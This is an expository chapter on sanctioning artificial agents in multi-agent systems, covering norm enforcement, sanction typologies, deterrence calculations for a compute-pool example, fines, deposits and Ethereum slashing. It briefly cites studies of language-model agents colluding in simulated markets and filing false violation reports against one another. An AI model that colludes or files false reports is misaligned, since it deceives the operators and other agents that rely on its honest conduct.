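# Sanctions for Artificial Agents: Fines, Reputation, Exclusion and Graduated Penalties

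## Norms, sanctions and the agents they are aimed at

In a multi-agent system, several programs, called agents, make their own decisions and act in a shared environment. Examples include programs that bid on an energy market and programs that compete for processor time in a data centre. An open system admits agents that different people have built for different purposes. Its operator cannot read the agents' internal states or rewrite their goals, so the operator has to influence their behaviour from outside, usually through norms and sanctions for breaking them.

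A norm is a rule about what agents in a system must, may or must not do, and which they are able to break. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) represents a norm as four parts in a fixed order: a condition that brings it into force, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline at which it lapses, and a sanction. One of the paper's examples is a speed limit for autonomous vehicles. The condition is being on a certain road, the prohibition covers any speed above 15 km/h, there is no deadline, and the sanction is a fine of 10,000 euros. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a norm as an expectation that one party has of another, which makes plain that a particular party holds the agent to account.

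### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation makes a violation technically impossible. The standard example, from *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007), is electronic chess, where the program accepts only legal moves. Enforcement leaves violations possible but monitors for them and punishes them with sanctions. The paper illustrates enforcement with an example adapted from the Spanish rules on organ transplants. The transplant organisation may not use racial data when it allocates organs. An inspector makes random checks every two months, and a hospital that has used such data pays a fine.

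Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a system as a set of connected states, where each path through the states is one possible course of events. Regimentation removes the paths on which somebody breaks a norm, while a sanction keeps those paths available but attaches a penalty to them.

Regimentation guarantees compliance, but it can be too burdensome to use for every norm. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a postal service. If the deliverer had to wait while the addressee opened each parcel and checked its condition, nobody would ever take delivery of damaged goods, but every delivery would be slow and the addressee would always have to be at home. Regimentation also prevents violations that would have done some good, and it requires the designer to foresee every legitimate move. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the rest. *Institutional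 AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language-model firms in simulated markets, still uses the terms "regimentation" and "enforcement", and adds a third, "meta-governance", for revising norms that turn out to work badly.

The instructions to inspect and to fine are themselves norms, and an inspector can neglect them. A second layer of norms can set penalties for the inspector, a third for whoever supervises the inspector, and so on. The series stops only at a layer that the designer has regimented, or at one whose violations nobody punishes, as with the rulings of a supreme court. Grossi and colleagues thought a single layer was enough for software, because the designer would program the enforcing agents and could count on their obedience. They added in a footnote that this would no longer hold once systems delegated enforcement to outside agents. That has since happened, at least in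 simulation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies systems in which competing agents report one another's violations, and some of the reports are false.

### What makes a consequence a sanction

Nardin and colleagues define a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose primary aim is to promote compliance. A reward can therefore be a sanction too, but from here on "sanction" on its own means a penalty.

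Many bad consequences are not sanctions under this definition. If an agent submits an oversized job and crashes for lack of memory, the crash harms the agent, but nobody has reacted to what it did. Nardin and colleagues exclude such "automatic" sanctions from their scheme for this reason. They draw on the sociologist Jack Gibbs, who argued in 1966 that a reaction counts as a sanction only if it meets certain criteria, including that it refers to a norm and that at least one enforcer applies it.

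An authority's deliberate and unwelcome act is not always a sanction. In *Sanctioning*, the legal philosopher Lucas Miotto gives the case of a merchant who must pay tax on the fish he sells. The tax is not a sanction, because selling fish is not wrong. The same holds for an investigator whose superiors take her off a case for reasons other than misconduct. In a software system, a usage fee differs from a fine in the same way. If the sums are equal, an agent that looks only at its balance has no reason to tell them apart, but other agents may. Nardin and colleagues report a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro that compared imposing a loss alone with imposing the same kind of loss and signalling that a norm exists and deserves respect. Compliance was higher with the signal, in agents designed to register how important a norm was to their group.

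Whether compensation counts as a sanction is disputed. Miotto imagines a thief whom the authorities order only to return a stolen car. The order is unwelcome and responds to a wrong, but Miotto doubts that it is a sanction, since the thief only gives back what the owner is due. An order to pay the car's value to the state would look much more like one. Nardin and colleagues, however, list a demand for compensation among their punishments. The disagreement matters in practice when monitoring is patchy, because an agent that only has to return its takings when caught still gains on average.

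The requirement that a sanction aim at compliance also does not fit every case easily. Miotto points to orders that authorities make purely to prevent further harm, such as seizing a drug producer's equipment. These look like sanctions, although the authorities may not be trying to make anyone comply. It helps to distinguish deterrence from containment. Deterrence prevents a violation because the agent expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. Containment prevents further harm by limiting what a violator can do, whether or not it responds to threats. A fine can only deter, but a suspension may do both, and it continues to contain an agent that it has failed to deter.

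### Six dimensions of a sanction

The typology of Nardin and colleagues sorts sanctions along six dimensions, which they collected from law, sociology, psychology and earlier work on software agents.

A sanction's purpose is the effect it should have. Punishment and reward change the target's incentives, while the other three purposes change what it is able to do. Incapacitation restricts the target's actions for a time, guidance shows it how to comply, and enablement gives it the opportunity or means to do so. Incapacitation resembles regimentation, except that regimentation prevents an action permanently.

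The issuer of a formal sanction is a recognised authority, while the issuer of an informal one is another member. Locus is whether the sender directs the sanction at itself, as in guilt or a private loss of trust, or at somebody else. Mode is direct if the sanction affects the target at once and indirect if it works through the later decisions of others. Polarity is negative for a penalty and positive for a reward. Discernability is whether the target can readily notice the sanction. A target will not easily connect an unnoticed penalty with the act that provoked it, which is a serious defect if the target is supposed to learn from the penalty.

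The running example is an electricity market with an energy provider, brokers, a regulatory agency and households that sell solar power. The dimensions show how three penalties in this market differ: a fine, a suspension and damage to a reputation.

| Dimension | Regulator fines a provider 1–5% of its monthly profit | Regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days | Households tell others that a partner is unreliable |
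|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment | Incapacitation | Punishment |
| Issuer | Formal | Formal | Informal |
| Locus | Other-directed | Other-directed | Other-directed |
| Mode | Direct | Direct | Indirect |
| Polarity | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Discernability | Noticeable | Noticeable | Unnoticeable |

The typology does not classify sanctions by severity, so a fine of one credit and a fine of a thousand fall into the same cell. An older classification by the sociologist Richard Morris, which Nardin and colleagues review, did range from light to heavy. A designer can use the typology to identify the available kinds of penalty, but not to decide how large a penalty should be or how to order penalties on a penalty ladder.

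### From violation to sanction

The second half of Nardin and colleagues' work models the process that leads from an act to a sanction and back to the rules. The model has five functions. One agent may perform several of them, and the system may centralise them or spread them among its members.

The Detector observes the environment and determines whether an act violates or complies with a norm. The Evaluator decides whether to impose a sanction and which one to use. The Executor applies it. The Controller records what the Executor did and tracks the outcome, and the Legislator revises the norms and sanctions based on experience. Two stores of information connect these roles. De Jure contains the official norms and sanctions and links each violation to the sanctions available for it. De Facto records the violations observed, the sanctions applied and how well they worked. The two stores may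 differ, for example when an official penalty is never imposed.

One example of a violation comes from the electricity market. A broker pays households $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they deliver at least 1,000 kWh in a month, and $0.02 if they deliver less. Three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, go on holiday together and agree to pool their spare solar power, at least 350 kWh each. If each supplied exactly 350 kWh, they would earn $52.50. But Mary has ignored the manufacturer's advice on servicing her panel, and it malfunctions. If it supplied nothing, the group would earn only $14 for the remaining 700 kWh.

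Acting as Detectors, John and Joseph compare the shortfall with the norm in De Jure that a coalition member must supply what it promised. As Evaluators, they then consider the responses De Jure lists, including asking Mary for compensation, urging her to have the panel serviced, and warning others about her. They may also do nothing. John has had good experiences with Mary and treats the failure as an exception. Joseph has no history with her, so he checks the shared part of De Facto to see what people usually do in such cases and decides to tell others that she is unreliable. He does this as Executor, then as Controller records the sanction and watches whether Mary still finds partners. He raises his rating of the sanction for that kind of fault if she does not, and lowers it if she does. A Legislator might later compare De Jure with De Facto and add a duty to service panels before joining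 a coalition.

Two people have judged the same violation and reached opposite results. Nardin and colleagues want this flexibility because people consider history and circumstances when they punish. The drawback is that a member thinking of breaking a norm can no longer tell from the rules what the penalty will be. Joseph's test of success is also questionable, because it measures whether the penalty hurt, when the purpose was to get panels serviced. The general model gives the Controller a better measure, which is the target's later behaviour.

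### A sanction in code

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, implemented part of this model by extending the Normative Programming Language, in which a sanction was just another obligation. In the extended language, NPL(s), a sanction has its own rule, separate from the norm that invokes it. Their introductory program, which has two agents, alice and bob, appears below with new comments after the double slashes.

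```
norm n1: v1(X) & X > 5                    // trigger: a value over five
  -> obligation(alice, true, b(0),
       '3 seconds')                       // the task and its time limit
  if unfulfilled: sr1(alice, X).          // on failure, go to rule sr1

sanction-rule sr1(A, V): not emergency(A) // an emergency excuses A
  -> sanction(A, fine(V)).                // otherwise A owes V

norm n2: sanction(A, fine(X)) & extra(C)  // trigger: an agent owes a fine
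  -> obligation(bob, true,
       apply_fine(A, X*C),                // bob must collect X times C
       '2 seconds')
  if unfulfilled: sr2.                    // on failure, go to rule sr2

sanction-rule sr2
  -> sanction(bob, remove_from_systems).  // bob loses its place
```

Suppose the value 20 arrives. It exceeds 5, so norm n1 comes into force and gives alice three seconds to bring about the state b(0). If alice misses the deadline and has no emergency, rule sr1 produces the fact that alice owes a fine of 20. That fact, together with a multiplier of 10, activates norm n2, which gives bob two seconds to collect 200 from alice. If bob fails to do so, rule sr2 produces a second sanction, which removes bob from the system.

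The program contains the layers of enforcement that Grossi and colleagues described. The first norm governs alice and the second governs the enforcer, bob, but no third norm governs whoever removes bob. Yan and colleagues instead assume that the environment can carry out the removal by itself. They need some such assumption because the interpreter only computes that a sanction is due. An agent or the underlying platform must read the resulting fact and act on it before alice's balance changes.

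Yan and colleagues also built agents around the language for a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. Those agents detect, evaluate and execute, but the team left the Controller and the Legislator for later. The Executors always obey, so the program shows how a system can issue sanctions but not how it would find out whether they work.

### Three kinds of agent and a compute pool

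How a penalty affects an agent depends on how the agent decides. An agent that calculates expected payoffs compares the gain from a violation with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Yan and colleagues describe an agent of this type, by Fagundes and others, that weighs what it would lose by a violation and the probability of detection before each decision. A learning agent tries actions, or copies those of others, and repeats those that have been rewarded. A language-model agent uses a large language model to decide and typically receives its norms as ordinary sentences. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey of older and newer agent systems, contrasts these implicit, linguistic norms with the formal rules of earlier systems, where special enforcer agents imposed fines or exclusions. According to Ye and Steinhardt, the usual assumptions about rational choice do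 not hold for language-model agents, because training and prompting shape their behaviour and can shift it in unexpected ways.

A small example with fixed numbers makes it possible to compare penalties across all three. Several agents share a pool of processors, and a norm sets each agent a quota per round. An agent that stays within its quota earns 5 credits a round. An agent that exceeds it earns 10 more, for a total of 15, and slows down the other agents' jobs. The operator could regiment the quota with a hard cap, but processors would then stand idle whenever demand was low, so the operator enforces the quota with sanctions instead. Monitoring is imperfect, and the detection probability *p*, the chance that the system notices and sanctions a given violation, is 0.25.

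Agents also care less about later credits than about present ones. The discount factor, written δ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each round it must wait. In the pool δ is 0.9, so 5 credits in the next round are worth 4.5 now, and 5 credits in the round after that are worth 4.05. The value of honest membership, counting the current round, is the sum of the whole series:

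5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ) = 5 / 0.1 = 50 credits.

Exceeding the quota in every round without ever being penalised would be worth 15 / 0.1 = 150 credits. The operator has to close that gap of 100 credits with fines, marks on a reputation score, suspensions or expulsion. Whether a threat is large enough depends on the gain, the detection probability and the delay together.

The three kinds of agent take account of the 0.25 probability of detection in different ways. Given this probability, a calculator can use it directly in its calculation. A learner has to discover it by breaking the norm, and it learns slowly. On average, three violations go unpunished before the first penalty, and nearly a third of learners (0.75⁴, or 32%) would get through their first four violations without one. A language-model agent's instructions may state that the monitor catches one violation in four, but nothing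 in the agent's design guarantees that it will weigh this information as a calculator would.

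## When a threatened penalty deters: gain, detection and delay

In each round, a calculating agent in the compute pool compares two payoffs. Staying within the quota brings 5 credits. Exceeding it brings 15, less a penalty *F* if the monitor notices, which happens with probability *p*. The average payoff of a violation is therefore 15 − *pF*, and a self-interested agent complies when this is no more than 5. With *g* for the gain from the violation, here 10 credits, the condition is

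*pF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g* / *p*.

At *p* = 0.25, the penalty must be at least 40 credits. At exactly 40 the agent is indifferent, so a cautious operator would charge slightly more. With perfect monitoring, which Dell'Anna and colleagues assume for their speed limit, *p* is 1 and 10 credits are enough. The condition also assumes that the agent can pay. An agent that owns only 20 credits loses no more from a fine of 40 than from a fine of 20.

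The economist Gary Becker gave this calculation its modern form. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everybody else but different benefits and costs. That is a contentious claim about people, but it is literally true of a program written to maximise its balance.

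### The case for rare checks and high penalties

The condition fixes only the product of *p* and *F*. A penalty of 40 credits at a detection probability of 0.25 deters exactly as well as 1,000 credits at 0.01 or 10,000 at 0.001. To find the cheapest combination, Becker wrote down the total loss that offences cause to society:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net damage they do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the total cost of punishment, where *pO* is the number of offences punished, *f* is the size of each punishment (the *F* of the pool), and *b* is the cost to society of each unit of punishment. For fines, *b* is about zero because somebody else receives what the offender pays. For imprisonment, *b* is above 1 because society bears the cost of guards and buildings as well as the prisoner's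 loss.

If offenders respond only to the product *pf*, halving *p* and doubling *f* reduces the cost of detection and leaves the number of offences, the damage and the cost of punishment unchanged. The authority can keep repeating this step, so the loss is smallest when *p* is close to zero and *f* is very large. If one check in the pool costs the operator 2 credits and always reveals a violation, checking each agent in a quarter of all rounds costs 0.5 credits per agent per round, while checking in one round out of a hundred costs 0.02.

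Even with moderate penalties, the cheapest policy usually tolerates some violations. Stigler (1974, originally 1970) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but the expense would be enormous. An operator should add checks only as long as each one prevents more damage than it costs.

### Delay

Penalties often arrive some time after the violation, for instance because the operator reviews its logs only once a week. If the penalty comes *d* rounds late, an agent with discount factor δ multiplies it by δ a total of *d* times, and the condition becomes

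*p* δᵈ *F* ≥ *g*.

The smallest penalty that deters a violation in the pool then depends heavily on how patient the agent is.

| Delay in rounds | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40.4 | 44.4 | 80 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 67.7 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 114.7 | 40,960 |

An operator that knew the agents' discount factor δ could offset the delay by adding interest to the penalty, at 11.1% per round if δ = 0.9. In an open system the operator does not know δ, and a rate set for patient agents is too low to deter impatient ones. Imposing the penalty sooner works for both.

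The effect of delay is less clear for penalties other than fines. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, the criminologist Nagin points out that it is always better to put off a fine, whereas a person may rationally want to get another kind of punishment over with. An agent that simply discounts future losses doesn't dread a coming penalty, but timing can still matter to it. It might prefer a suspension today, when it has no jobs to run, to one next week, when it has many.

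### Attitudes to risk

A violation is a gamble, and so far the agent has cared only about the average result. Becker's formula is more general. If an offender ends up with *Y* when nobody catches it and *Y* − *f* otherwise, the expected utility of the offence is

*p U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) *U*(*Y*),

where *U* is the value the offender places on each outcome. For a risk-neutral agent, *U* is a straight line and the threshold of 40 credits stands. Suppose instead that an agent with 100 credits in its account values a balance at its square root, so that losses hurt more than equal gains please. A penalty of 37.3 credits is then enough to deter it. An agent that values a balance at its square is attracted to risk, and needs a penalty of 48.5.

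The difference grows when the operator checks less often. At *p* = 0.1, it takes a penalty of 100 credits to deter the risk-neutral agent and about 80 to deter the risk-averse one. No fine deters the risk-seeking agent. It prefers the gamble to compliance even when the fine would take its whole balance, which is 115 credits after a violation.

Becker found that raising *p* by some percentage deters a risk-seeking offender more than raising *f* by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds for a risk-averse offender. He therefore confined the argument for minimal monitoring to offenders who are neutral or averse to risk, and recommended moderate values of both *p* and *f* for risk-seeking ones. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008) adds that when offenders are risk-averse, lowering *p* and raising the fine to keep deterrence constant reduces the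 expected fine, and so the revenue. In the example, the expected fine drops from 9.3 credits per violation to about 8. This drop reflects the burden that the added risk places on offenders, and the lost revenue can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

The designer of a software agent chooses its attitude to risk. A program that maximises its expected number of credits is risk-neutral, while Lopes Cardoso, in a thesis on electronic contracts, gave each simulated agent its own risk tolerance. The operator of an open system seldom knows the risk attitudes of the agents in it.

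### Wrongful penalties

Monitors also make mistakes against agents that have kept the norm. If a compliant agent incurs the penalty with probability *q*, its payoff falls from 5 to 5 − *qF*, and compliance pays only when

(*p* − *q*) *F* ≥ *g*.

The minimum penalty in the pool rises from 40 credits to 50 when *q* = 0.05, and to 100 when *q* = 0.15. No penalty deters when *q* equals *p*.

Larger penalties compensate for the errors, but they also cost honest agents more. At *q* = 0.05 and a penalty of 50, an honest agent loses an average of 2.5 credits a round, half its earnings. Once *q* exceeds one in twelve, the smallest penalty that deters violations costs honest agents more than the 5 credits they earn each round, so they would do better to leave. Rare checks with huge penalties spread the burden very unevenly among honest agents. If the operator lowers *p* to 0.01 and *q* is 0.001, the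 penalty must be 1,111 credits, so one mistaken penalty costs an honest agent 222 rounds of income.

In the formula, missing five more violators in a hundred weakens deterrence as much as penalising five more innocent agents in a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this equivalence as the standard result in the economics of law enforcement, and show that it does not hold when people are not risk-neutral. Stigler also held that convicting the innocent encourages crime, and he counted the loss of public confidence as a further harm.

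The legal economist Lando disputes that convicting the wrong person always weakens deterrence. Someone who decides against robbing a bank does not risk being convicted of that robbery, because there is no robbery to investigate. He may still be convicted of someone else's robbery, but abstaining does not create that risk. The two views apply to different kinds of error. If a faulty meter shows that an honest agent has exceeded its quota, complying carries a risk of punishment, and *q* belongs in the condition. If the operator charges one agent with another's excess, and is equally likely to do so whatever the first agent does, the expected loss is the same whether or not that agent complies, so it cancels out. The mistake still weakens deterrence if the real culprit escapes, since that lowers *p*.

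Errors can also discourage behaviour that breaks no norm. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) weighs this "chilling" of harmless acts against deterrence when choosing how much evidence to require. An agent in the pool might stay far below its quota so that a misreading cannot push it over, leaving processors idle. Requiring stronger evidence reduces such caution but lets more violators go unpunished.

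### Marginal deterrence

If a severe penalty deters theft, it may seem sensible to attach the most severe one available to every violation. Stigler's objection is that an offender also chooses how serious an offence to commit. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000, and if a minor assault carries the death penalty, an attacker has nothing more to lose by killing. Marginal deterrence is the incentive to choose the lesser violation over the greater. It requires the expected penalty to rise at least as fast as the gain. For two violations with the same detection probability, that means

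*p* (*F*₂ − *F*₁) ≥ *g*₂ − *g*₁.

Suppose an agent with an urgent job would gain 35 credits by exceeding its quota and 50 by seizing every processor in the pool. If both violations carry a penalty of 120 credits, each has an expected cost of 30. The agent will seize everything, because that leaves it 20 credits ahead rather than 5. Raising the penalty for seizure to 200 makes it unprofitable, so the agent chooses the smaller violation. The operator could achieve the same by watching more closely for seizures. Stigler expected authorities to do both, pursuing larger crimes more tenaciously and punishing them more severely.

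The need for marginal deterrence limits Becker's scheme, because an operator that uses its heaviest penalty on small violations has nothing left to discourage large ones. A flat penalty high enough to deter every violation would avoid this problem, but some agents will break the norm anyway, either because they gain more than the operator foresaw or because they cannot lose more than they own.

Repetition also pushes violators towards large offences, because a few large violations are safer for them than many small ones that bring the same total. The chance that the monitor catches at least one of *n* violations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which in the pool reaches 94% after ten. Stigler adds that *p* rises after each arrest, because the authorities learn the offender's habits. He sees less need for severity towards first offenders, who may have broken the rule almost by accident. He treats setting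 a penalty as partly a problem of statistical inference, in which each further observation gives a better estimate of how prone somebody is to offend.

### Certainty and severity in human offenders

For a risk-neutral agent facing an immediate fine, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *F*, but research on crime has found that people respond differently. Tyler's (2025) literature review ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Department of Justice's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. It draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it is hardly independent of his review.

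Nagin bases his judgement about severity on five studies of imprisonment. One examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one serious conviction who had been tried for a second serious offence but not convicted of it. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two other studies looked at young people reaching the age at which they face adult courts and harsher penalties. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18. A national survey found that young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching adult age, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

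The fifth study was a randomised trial of ways to collect overdue court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well. Nagin concludes that additional severity has diminishing returns, because the first weeks of a sentence deter but adding years to an already long one deters little more. Even a certain penalty must be unpleasant to deter, so the evidence supports trivial penalties less strongly than ranking certainty above severity might suggest.

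How much of this applies to software depends on the explanation. Impatience applies to any agent that discounts the future, provided the penalty takes effect over time. At δ = 0.9, a penalty of one credit a round, starting at once and lasting 20 rounds, has a present cost of 8.8 credits. Doubling its length to 40 rounds raises the cost to only 9.9, whereas doubling the detection probability doubles the expected cost. Increasing a lump-sum fine does not have these diminishing returns.

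The analogy between people and artificial agents is weaker for perception. People act on what they believe about their chances of being caught, but a calculating agent can read the detection probability *p* and the penalty *F* from the system's published rules and use them without distortion. The gap between belief and the actual values returns if the operator conceals how closely it monitors, or if the agent has to learn the penalties by experience.

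Nagin also suggests that arrest itself brings informal penalties, such as censure by family and loss of social standing, even when the sentence is mild. Software agents face something similar only where others learn of the violation and treat the violator differently. Becker reasoned that since the certainty of punishment deters offenders more than its severity, they must be attracted to risk. This follows within his model, but impatience and informal penalties could produce the same pattern in offenders who are not attracted to risk, so his inference gives an operator little reason to expect risk-seeking agents.

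### An agent that makes the calculation

Several programs carry out this reasoning explicitly, using a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The agent uses the model to compute a policy (a choice of action for every state) that maximises its expected total reward.

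Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (2010), added norms to such a model. The agent first selects the norms it will consider breaking and deletes every action that would violate the others. For each selected norm, it makes a copy of its model in which it has already incurred the sanction. The sanction may remove some of its actions or change where they lead. Each forbidden action then leads into the copy with the detection probability *P*, and the agent continues in the original model with probability 1 − *P*. An ordinary planning algorithm can then work out which violations are worth committing.

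This method captures consequences that a comparison of one round's payoffs misses. Suppose that the operator of the pool imposes no fine but puts a permanent hard cap on any agent it catches. A capped agent earns 5 credits a round from then on, worth 50 in total. If *V* is the value of exceeding the quota until the monitor notices, then

*V* = 15 + 0.9 × (0.75 *V* + 0.25 × 50), which gives *V* ≈ 80.8 credits.

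Unlimited violation was worth 150, so the cap prevents much of the harm. But the agent still prefers to break the norm, because honest membership is worth only 50. The cap doesn't deter the agent, since the worst that can happen is that it has to behave like everybody else. A fine would have to reach 40 credits, the same threshold as before, to bring the value of violation down to 50.

Later researchers included penalties and detection probabilities in the norms themselves and called the result a Normative Markov Decision Process. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) used it for agents that must judge an electronic contract, including the risk of violations, before signing it. In a fuller account, Fagundes, Ossowski, Cerquides and Noriega (2016) distinguished norm-compliant agents from self-interested ones, which treat a norm as one more disadvantage to weigh.

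An operator can use the same model to work out what its monitoring is worth. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated ten agents travelling along one-way lanes for a million time steps. The agents knew the norms and the detection probability but could not see one another. An agent caught going the wrong way paid a penalty and had to turn round. Monitoring costs rose exponentially with the detection probability, and each sanction cost a fixed amount. Income from penalties covered these costs up to a detection probability of about 0.09, and the surplus was greatest at 0.03. The paper warns that such light monitoring may allow enough violations to defeat the norms' purpose of keeping agents out of each other's way.

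*Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler case in which a driver can park legally for a reward of 20 or illegally for 50. If a warden notices the illegal parking, the driver gets −100 instead. Both places are equally far from the start, so a driver who maximizes expected reward is indifferent when 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20, at *p* = 0.2. Detection lowers the driver's reward by 150, from 50 to −100, because the penalty replaces the reward for parking. If the operator of the compute pool likewise took back all 15 credits that a detected violator had earned in the round, its minimum fine would fall from 40 credits to 25.

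Some norm-aware agents compare their options on several separate attributes. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger agent that can buy a train ticket or risk a fine. The agent adjusts the cost of the fine for the likelihood of paying it, as Becker's offender would. But it also counts a loss of reputation against fare-dodging and a contribution to the public good in favour of the ticket, and its designer specifies preferences among these attributes without adding them up. For such an agent, *pF* ≥ *g* is only part of the decision, and it may buy the ticket even when the expected fine is lower than the fare.

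## Fines: setting, collecting and revising them

A fine of at least *g* / *p* deters a calculating agent, provided that the operator knows the gain *g* and can collect the fine, and that the loss matters to whoever makes the decisions. An open system guarantees none of these conditions.

### How a fine reaches an agent

The simplest fine is a deduction from an account that the operator keeps. In the compute pool, the operator credits each agent's account with its earnings every round, so it can deduct a 40-credit fine from the same account without the agent's cooperation. An agent can avoid the fine by moving its earnings elsewhere after every round, because the operator can deduct only credits that are still in the account.

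In a breach payment, two agents agree by contract that whichever fails to deliver will owe the other a stated sum. If one does fail, the platform transfers the money or records the debt. The parties can fit the sum to the deal, which an operator with a single tariff cannot do. But if the platform only records the debt, someone still has to collect it. A deposit avoids this problem because the agent hands over the money before it acts and loses it if it breaks the norm.

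A negative reward is a training signal rather than a payment. Learning algorithms adjust an agent's behaviour to increase a number called the reward, and a designer can subtract a penalty from that number whenever the agent breaks a norm. This requires access to the training process, which the operator of an open system does not have. The operator can charge the account, but only the agent's owner can make the charge lower the reward. Once the owner has trained and deployed the agent, a fine changes its behaviour only if its program uses the account balance to choose actions.

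Software agents generally own nothing in law, so the person or company that runs them bears the loss from a fine. This makes little difference if the owner built the agent to maximise its balance, since a fine lowers that balance. But if the agent's objective is the number of jobs it completes, a fine of 40 credits has no effect on its choices. Deterrence then depends on the owner noticing the charges, tracing them to the quota and changing the program. If the owner reads the accounts every ten rounds, the agent may commit ten more violations before the owner responds.

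Who receives the fines also affects incentives. An operator that keeps them profits from violations and may choose the kind of light monitoring that raised the most money in the traffic simulation by Fagundes and colleagues. Paying the victims compensates them but also gives them a reason to report violations that never happened. If the operator divides the money equally among all members, the violator gets some of it back. In a pool of four agents, a fine of 40 would cost the violator only 30, so the operator would have to charge 53.3 to make the violator lose 40. Destroying the money avoids these problems but leaves the victims uncompensated.

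### Agents that cannot pay

A person is judgment-proof if he cannot pay the damages a court could award against him. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a person ignores any liability beyond his assets, so he takes too little care to prevent accidents and engages in dangerous activities too often. He also has little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover sums he would never have to pay.

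The same limit applies in the pool. If an agent holds *W* credits when the fine falls due, it cannot lose more than *W*, and the deterrence condition becomes

*p* × min(*F*, *W*) ≥ *g*.

An agent holding 25 credits can lose no more than 25, however large the official fine. If the detection probability is 0.25, its expected loss is at most 6.25 credits, so a violation that gains it 10 credits leaves it at least 3.75 ahead on average. To deter it, the operator must raise the detection probability to 10/25, or 0.4. An agent with 10 credits complies only if detection is certain, and no fine deters an agent with less.

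Agents' limited funds are a serious problem for Becker's combination of rare checks and huge penalties. At a detection probability of 0.01, the fine has to be 1,000 credits, and any agent with less than that is judgment-proof because it cannot pay in full. The operator must therefore pay for more monitoring when agents are poorer.

Owners can also keep their agents poor on purpose. Somebody with 1,000 credits could run 40 agents with 25 credits each, and an operator that fined only the offending agent's account could collect at most 25 credits. Holding owners liable for their agents' fines solves this if the operator knows who the owners are and can collect from them.

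### Deposits and what they cost

Suppose every agent entering the pool must deposit 40 credits, which it gets back when it leaves. An agent that the monitor catches exceeding its quota forfeits the deposit and must either replace it at once or leave. The operator can collect this fine regardless of what else the agent holds, because it already has the deposit.

The duty to replace the deposit is essential because losing the refund alone would not deter an agent that plans to stay for 20 more rounds. The agent values a refund that far off at only 40 × 0.9²⁰, or about 4.9 credits, whereas replacing the deposit costs it the full 40 credits now.

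The deposit also costs honest entrants something, because they cannot use the money while it is held. At δ = 0.9, 40 credits returned one round later are worth 36, so the deposit costs an honest agent 4 of the 5 credits it earns each round. At δ = 0.99 it costs only 0.4. A deposit of *D* credits costs *D*(1 − δ) a round, so an honest agent with δ = 0.9 will not join if *D* is above 50. Deterring violations requires *D* to be at least 10/*p*, which is above 50 when *p* is below 0.2, so no deposit can then both deter violations and attract these agents.

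Wrongful penalties narrow the range further. An error rate of 0.05 raises the minimum penalty to 50 credits. Depositing that much costs an honest agent 5 credits in lost use, which is all it earns. Wrongful forfeits then leave it, on average, worse off than if it had stayed out. The operator could pay interest on deposits, but would have to fund the interest itself.

A deposit also excludes honest agents that cannot afford it, such as a newcomer with 25 credits. Shavell argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005) that a minimum asset requirement can likewise keep out people whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks. With compulsory insurance, poor entrants need only pay a premium. But insurance makes them careful only if the insurer can observe their conduct and charge careless clients more.

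### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has enforced norms with deposits since 2020. Programs called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. Each must deposit, or stake, at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. A validator that proposes two different blocks for the same time slot, or casts votes that contradict each other in certain ways, loses some or all of its stake and is removed from the set of validators, a penalty called "slashing".

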